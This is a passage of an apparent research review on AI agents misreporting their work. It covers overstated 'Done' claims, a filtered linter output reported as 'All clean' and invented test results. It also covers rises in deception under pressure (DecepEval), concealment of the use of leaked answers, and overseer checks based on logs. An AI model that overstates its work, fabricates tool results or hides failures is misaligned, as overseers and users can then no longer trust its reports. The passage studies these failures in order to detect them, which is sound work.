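| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Giving a wrong total |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Citing a health check of an older version |

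The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. Misreported quantities make up 11 of the 339 claims (3.2%), and misreported check results make up 21 (6.2%).

These percentages describe only disputed claims, so they don't show how often agents get a count wrong. An agent that misreported a third of its counts could still produce a share this small if its reports contained few counts. The sample also overrepresents errors that users notice. Users notice a broken feature as soon as they try it, but few recount a total, so 3.2% may understate how common wrong quantities are.

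Most of the overstated successes involved real work. In one case, an agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page still requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. In another case, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds when tested with a stand-in for its host program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

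### A wrong count and an unsupported "All clean"

One of the 11 wrong quantities was a count of pending tasks. An agent added four task files to a project that had six, then reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. All four new files existed and only the total was wrong, since the folder held ten. Counting the new files twice would give 14, though the record doesn't show how the agent got the number. When the user asked about the jump, the agent listed the folder, found the correct total and fixed the project's status file.

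In a case about a check result, an agent ran Biome, a program that looks for errors and bad formatting in code. Its command discarded every line of the output that didn't contain the word "Checked", which left this:

`Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.`

The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside a list of problems, so the line proves only that Biome ran and changed nothing.

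Yang and colleagues put both cases in the same category, but the second is worse for the user. Anyone who knew the agent had added four tasks could see that six plus four isn't 14. "All clean" contains no such clue, and it gives the reader a reason to stop checking. A wrong count can also cause harm if someone acts on it, but here it didn't affect the work.

Across 286 cases, resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

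### How often reports go wrong, and how well a model finds the errors

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 work reports against the records. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The researchers call such claims unfaithful, though an unfaithful claim can still be true. The SWE-chat sessions date from early 2026, so they predate the newest models.

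The researchers then built a checker, FaithDetector, from GPT-6 Astra and their list of error types. It reads a report and the records that came before it, picks out the claims and compares each with the evidence. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that 484 claims, about one in five, were unfaithful.

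If we treat a claim that a checker doesn't flag as accepted, the results fit the measures s and f, the shares of good and bad claims that a checker accepts:

| Checker | Faithful claims accepted (s) | Unfaithful claims accepted (f) | Chance that an accepted claim is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple question | 95.8% | 40.3% | 90.2% |
| FaithDetector | 97.8% | 13.0% | 96.7% |

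FaithDetector cut false acceptances from 195 to 63 and false alarms from 78 to 42. It raised the researchers' main measure, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, from 80.42% to 93.06%. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling. FaithDetector found that the list had a "Load more" button instead, which asking the simple question had not revealed.

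The two methods differ in several ways, so the test can't show how much the list of error types contributed. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. Still, the result suggests that a capable model can check a report fairly well when it has the records and goes through the claims one by one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports much lower error rates. In a shared set of training tasks, a classifier flagged the model's final report as contradicting its actions in 0.18% of episodes, down from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates don't conflict with the 37% in the SWE-chat sample, because Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, while a single overconfident sentence counted against a report in SWE-chat. The trend across Claude models is more informative than the gap between the two studies.

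### When a tool's output misleads

FaithDetector compares a report with the records, which helps only if the records are right. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a case where they were wrong. A research assistant for a historical archive in New York searched 17,807 documents through a set of tools, one of which could return at most 20 documents. When someone asked about 1920, that tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched. The search worked, but the code that turned its result into text left out the limit.

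Jeffries built 40 cases around four such omissions. Each case had two versions of the output for the same result, one with misleading wording and one that stated the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times, for 1,200 answers. The rates for agents below come from the 32 cases he hadn't used to refine the grading.

To test verifiers, he wrote one false answer for each case and showed it to three models with each version of the output. Since the answer stayed the same, only the wording of the output could change the verdict.

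| What the misleading wording left out | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim | Verifiers' acceptance of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

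For the first three omissions, false acceptances fell from 90 out of 90 to zero. Models from different companies made the same mistake because they all read the same misleading text. A second model is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of error, even if it doesn't share the first model's tendencies.

The verifiers also needed the right question. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written from the misleading output and varied both what the verifiers knew and what he asked them. These are the shares they accepted:

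| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The models could recognise all of these errors, but only when they had the facts and were asked to use them. A verifier asked whether an answer is "supported" may reasonably check it only against the tool's output.

Some of the clearer outputs also included instructions about what not to claim, which may account for part of the improvement. Jeffries also chose cases with known defects and did not let the agents search again. The experiment shows how much damage misleading output can do but not how often tools produce it.

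Clearer wording barely helped with the identifiers. The user wanted the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number. Even when a label marked it as a document number, agents usually presented it as the scan number. Agents pointed out in only 7 of 120 answers that the output contained no scan number.

### Why running a tool isn't enough

An agent's report can be false even if the tool it used worked correctly. Suppose an agent saves a 200-word text, runs a word counter on it and gets 200. It then adds a three-word heading and reports "200 words, checked with a program," but the delivered text has 203 words.

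*AgentSWE* (2026) found something similar when it had coding agents build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with the records. The records contradicted six reports on newly built agents. In four of those, the builder claimed that the code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported a result for a file that differed from every version it had run.

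A test can also run on the right version and cover too little. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of failures in first attempts by ten models followed a clean local test run. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps whose tool calls the author's software could read. The study still confirmed 13 false claims of completion across the four agents. In one, Codex CLI began its message by saying that both functions were implemented, then reported that its own tests failed.

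Running a tool ensures that an agent's claim is true only if the command tests what the agent claims, the agent receives the full result, and the user receives the version that was tested. In the Biome case, the agent didn't receive the full result. The plugin test used a stand-in, so it didn't test what the agent claimed. Anthropic's classifier and the SWE-chat labels catch some of these failures, but checking only whether the agent ran its tests would miss them all.

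### From a wrong word count to harder claims

A user who catches a model misreporting a word count may reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong. They might conclude that a model that fails at something so simple shouldn't be trusted on whether its code works.

The best support for the argument is that both errors could come from a habit of assuming success. A model that puts the requested number under its text and an agent that reports "Done" after a partial fix would both be describing the result the user wanted. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that such a habit could arise because training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, while a failed command often produces only a short line of text that is easy to miss. The large share of overstated successes in SWE-chat fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

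False claims also seem to cluster. The 409 reports in the detection test averaged 5.8 claims each, and one claim in five was unfaithful. If errors were independent and every report had the same number of claims, about 73% of reports would contain at least one error, but fewer than 40% did. Differences in report length explain some of the gap, but one false claim still seems to be a reason to doubt the others in the same report. The cause may be a hard task rather than an unreliable model, however, since all the claims in a report concern the same piece of work.

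Counting errors also have their own causes, such as tokenization and the lack of a running tally, which don't prevent a model from reading "3 tests failed" in a log. An agent that runs a word counter will get the number right every time, but that isn't evidence of how it handles claims that no program can check.

How much a wrong count should lower our trust in a model depends on how often a model that doesn't assume success would make the same error. Suppose half of all models assume success, and these models misreport the length of a long text 90% of the time, while other models do so 80% of the time. A wrong count then raises the chance that a model assumes success only from 50% to 53%. But if the wrong count equals the requested number, which happens 70% of the time with models that assume success and 5% of the time with others, the chance rises to 93%. These invented figures illustrate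 why the kind of error matters more than the fact that the model made one.

A model can do better on one measure of honesty and worse on another that looks closely related. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models, but it did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. How well a model checks its own word counts is therefore a weak basis for predicting either result. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would measure false acceptance on counts and on finished tasks in the same models and check whether the two rates rise together after accounting for general ability.

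### Inability, carelessness and deception

A false report can have three causes. The model may have been unable to find the truth with the means it had. It may have been careless, and overlooked or never looked up something it could have found. Or it may have been deceptive, and written something it internally represented as false in order to get a result.

The session record often doesn't show why an agent misreported its work. The agent that miscounted the tasks got the right number as soon as it listed the folder, so it was able to count them, and it had no obvious reason to inflate the total. Carelessness is the most likely explanation. With Biome, the agent may have trimmed the output to keep it short or to avoid seeing errors. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the misreports they studied. An agent's admission doesn't help much either, since a model that gives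 in to every challenge will also "admit" mistakes it didn't make.

Experiments can separate the causes better, because they can change one condition at a time:

| Test | Inability | Carelessness | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing tool or fact | The report improves | It may not help | It may not help |
| Point to the relevant record and ask again | The error remains | The model usually corrects it | The model may correct it or persist |
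| Keep the facts fixed and change what the model stands to gain | No change | Little change, unless pressure makes the model hurry | More false claims that serve its goal |
| Examine its reasoning or internal activity | No sign of the truth | The truth is absent or unused | The model represents its own claim as false |

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the third test. It contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, and both versions of a task give the agent the same relevant facts, files and tools. One version is neutral, and the other adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to avoid detection, or a conflict between goals. A language model judged the results and agreed with human raters on 97 of 100 sampled cases. In tasks about reporting a tool's results, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deceptive behavior rose from 2.2% in the neutral versions to 36.8% in the others, and Claude Opus 5's rose from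 9.3% to 36.0%.

Inability can't easily explain such increases, because the facts didn't change. Carelessness might explain part of them, since a deadline could make a model check less. The neutral rates are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues count a mismatch between a model's statements and the information it had as deception if it serves the model's goal, and an agent that overlooked an error message could produce the same mismatch.

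In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether models mention failures without being asked about them. It gave them transcripts of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time, although Anthropic had picked transcripts in which a previous model had misled the user. Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did much better. The models had the information they needed to report the failures, but Anthropic concedes that there is no clear line between ignoring a mistake and missing it.

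A related test more strongly suggests concealment. Models solved problems in a system where they could come across leaked answers. When the instructions called using these answers "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention that they had used them. Most acknowledged it when asked directly, so they had the information and had left it out.

Evidence from inside a model could in principle be even stronger. While examining an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found a session in which the model had written two strategies for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively," though it had no way to run anything. A tool that translates internal activity into text described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. If the translation is right, the model represented its claim as false while writing it. But the translation comes from another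 trained model and may be wrong. The session also came from a set that monitoring had already flagged, so it can't show how often this happens.

Evidence of deception would be a sign that the model treats its own statement as false, together with a change in its behavior when it has something to gain. Finding the correct answer inside the model would not be enough. Datta and colleagues found correct letter counts in models that then gave a default answer of "1", and nobody would call that a lie.

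### What an overseer can ask for

An overseer doesn't need to know why a report is false to find out that it is. For a word count, three things are enough: the command, its raw output, and the text it was run on. With `wc`, a common program that counts words separated by white space, the first two might look like this:

`wc -w answer.txt`

`200 answer.txt`

The command shows which rule the agent applied and would have exposed the filter in the Biome case. The raw output shows what the program returned before the agent interpreted it. The text lets the overseer confirm that the agent measured what it delivered, which would have revealed the added heading and the untested file in *AgentSWE*.

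Command output should come from the system's log, because a model can invent it. When Anthropic asked models to run commands or read files without giving them a tool to do so, Claude Mythos 5 made up a result in 13% of cases. Software can do part of the work of comparing an agent's report with the log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses fixed rules to flag runs where the agent's final message claims that tests pass but its command log shows that it ran none. Outright shortcuts were rare in that study, where, in 12 runs, most of the 14 setups never took one and then reported the job as done. For a simple count, the overseer can rerun the command on the delivered text and use that result instead of the agent's figure.

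These records leave much unchecked. The tool may be faulty, like the verifier programs that counted the wrong part of a response, or its output may omit a limit, as in the archive. The command may be a poor test of what the user wanted. If the agent leaves a problem out of its report, there is no claim to compare with the log.

Many claims can't be checked against a single command. Checking that a task is complete means comparing the work with everything the user asked for, and checking an explanation of a bug means ruling out the other possible causes. The three records are most relevant to misreported observations and misattributed evidence, which account for at most 73 of the 339 disputed claims.

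Yang and colleagues propose that agents state the conditions under which they tested something and what remains untested. The agent reporting on the plugin would have given the 19-millisecond result with the stand-in and said that nobody had tried the real program. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. Because an agent could avoid false claims by hedging everything, they also suggest penalising reports that withhold real progress as well as those that overstate it.
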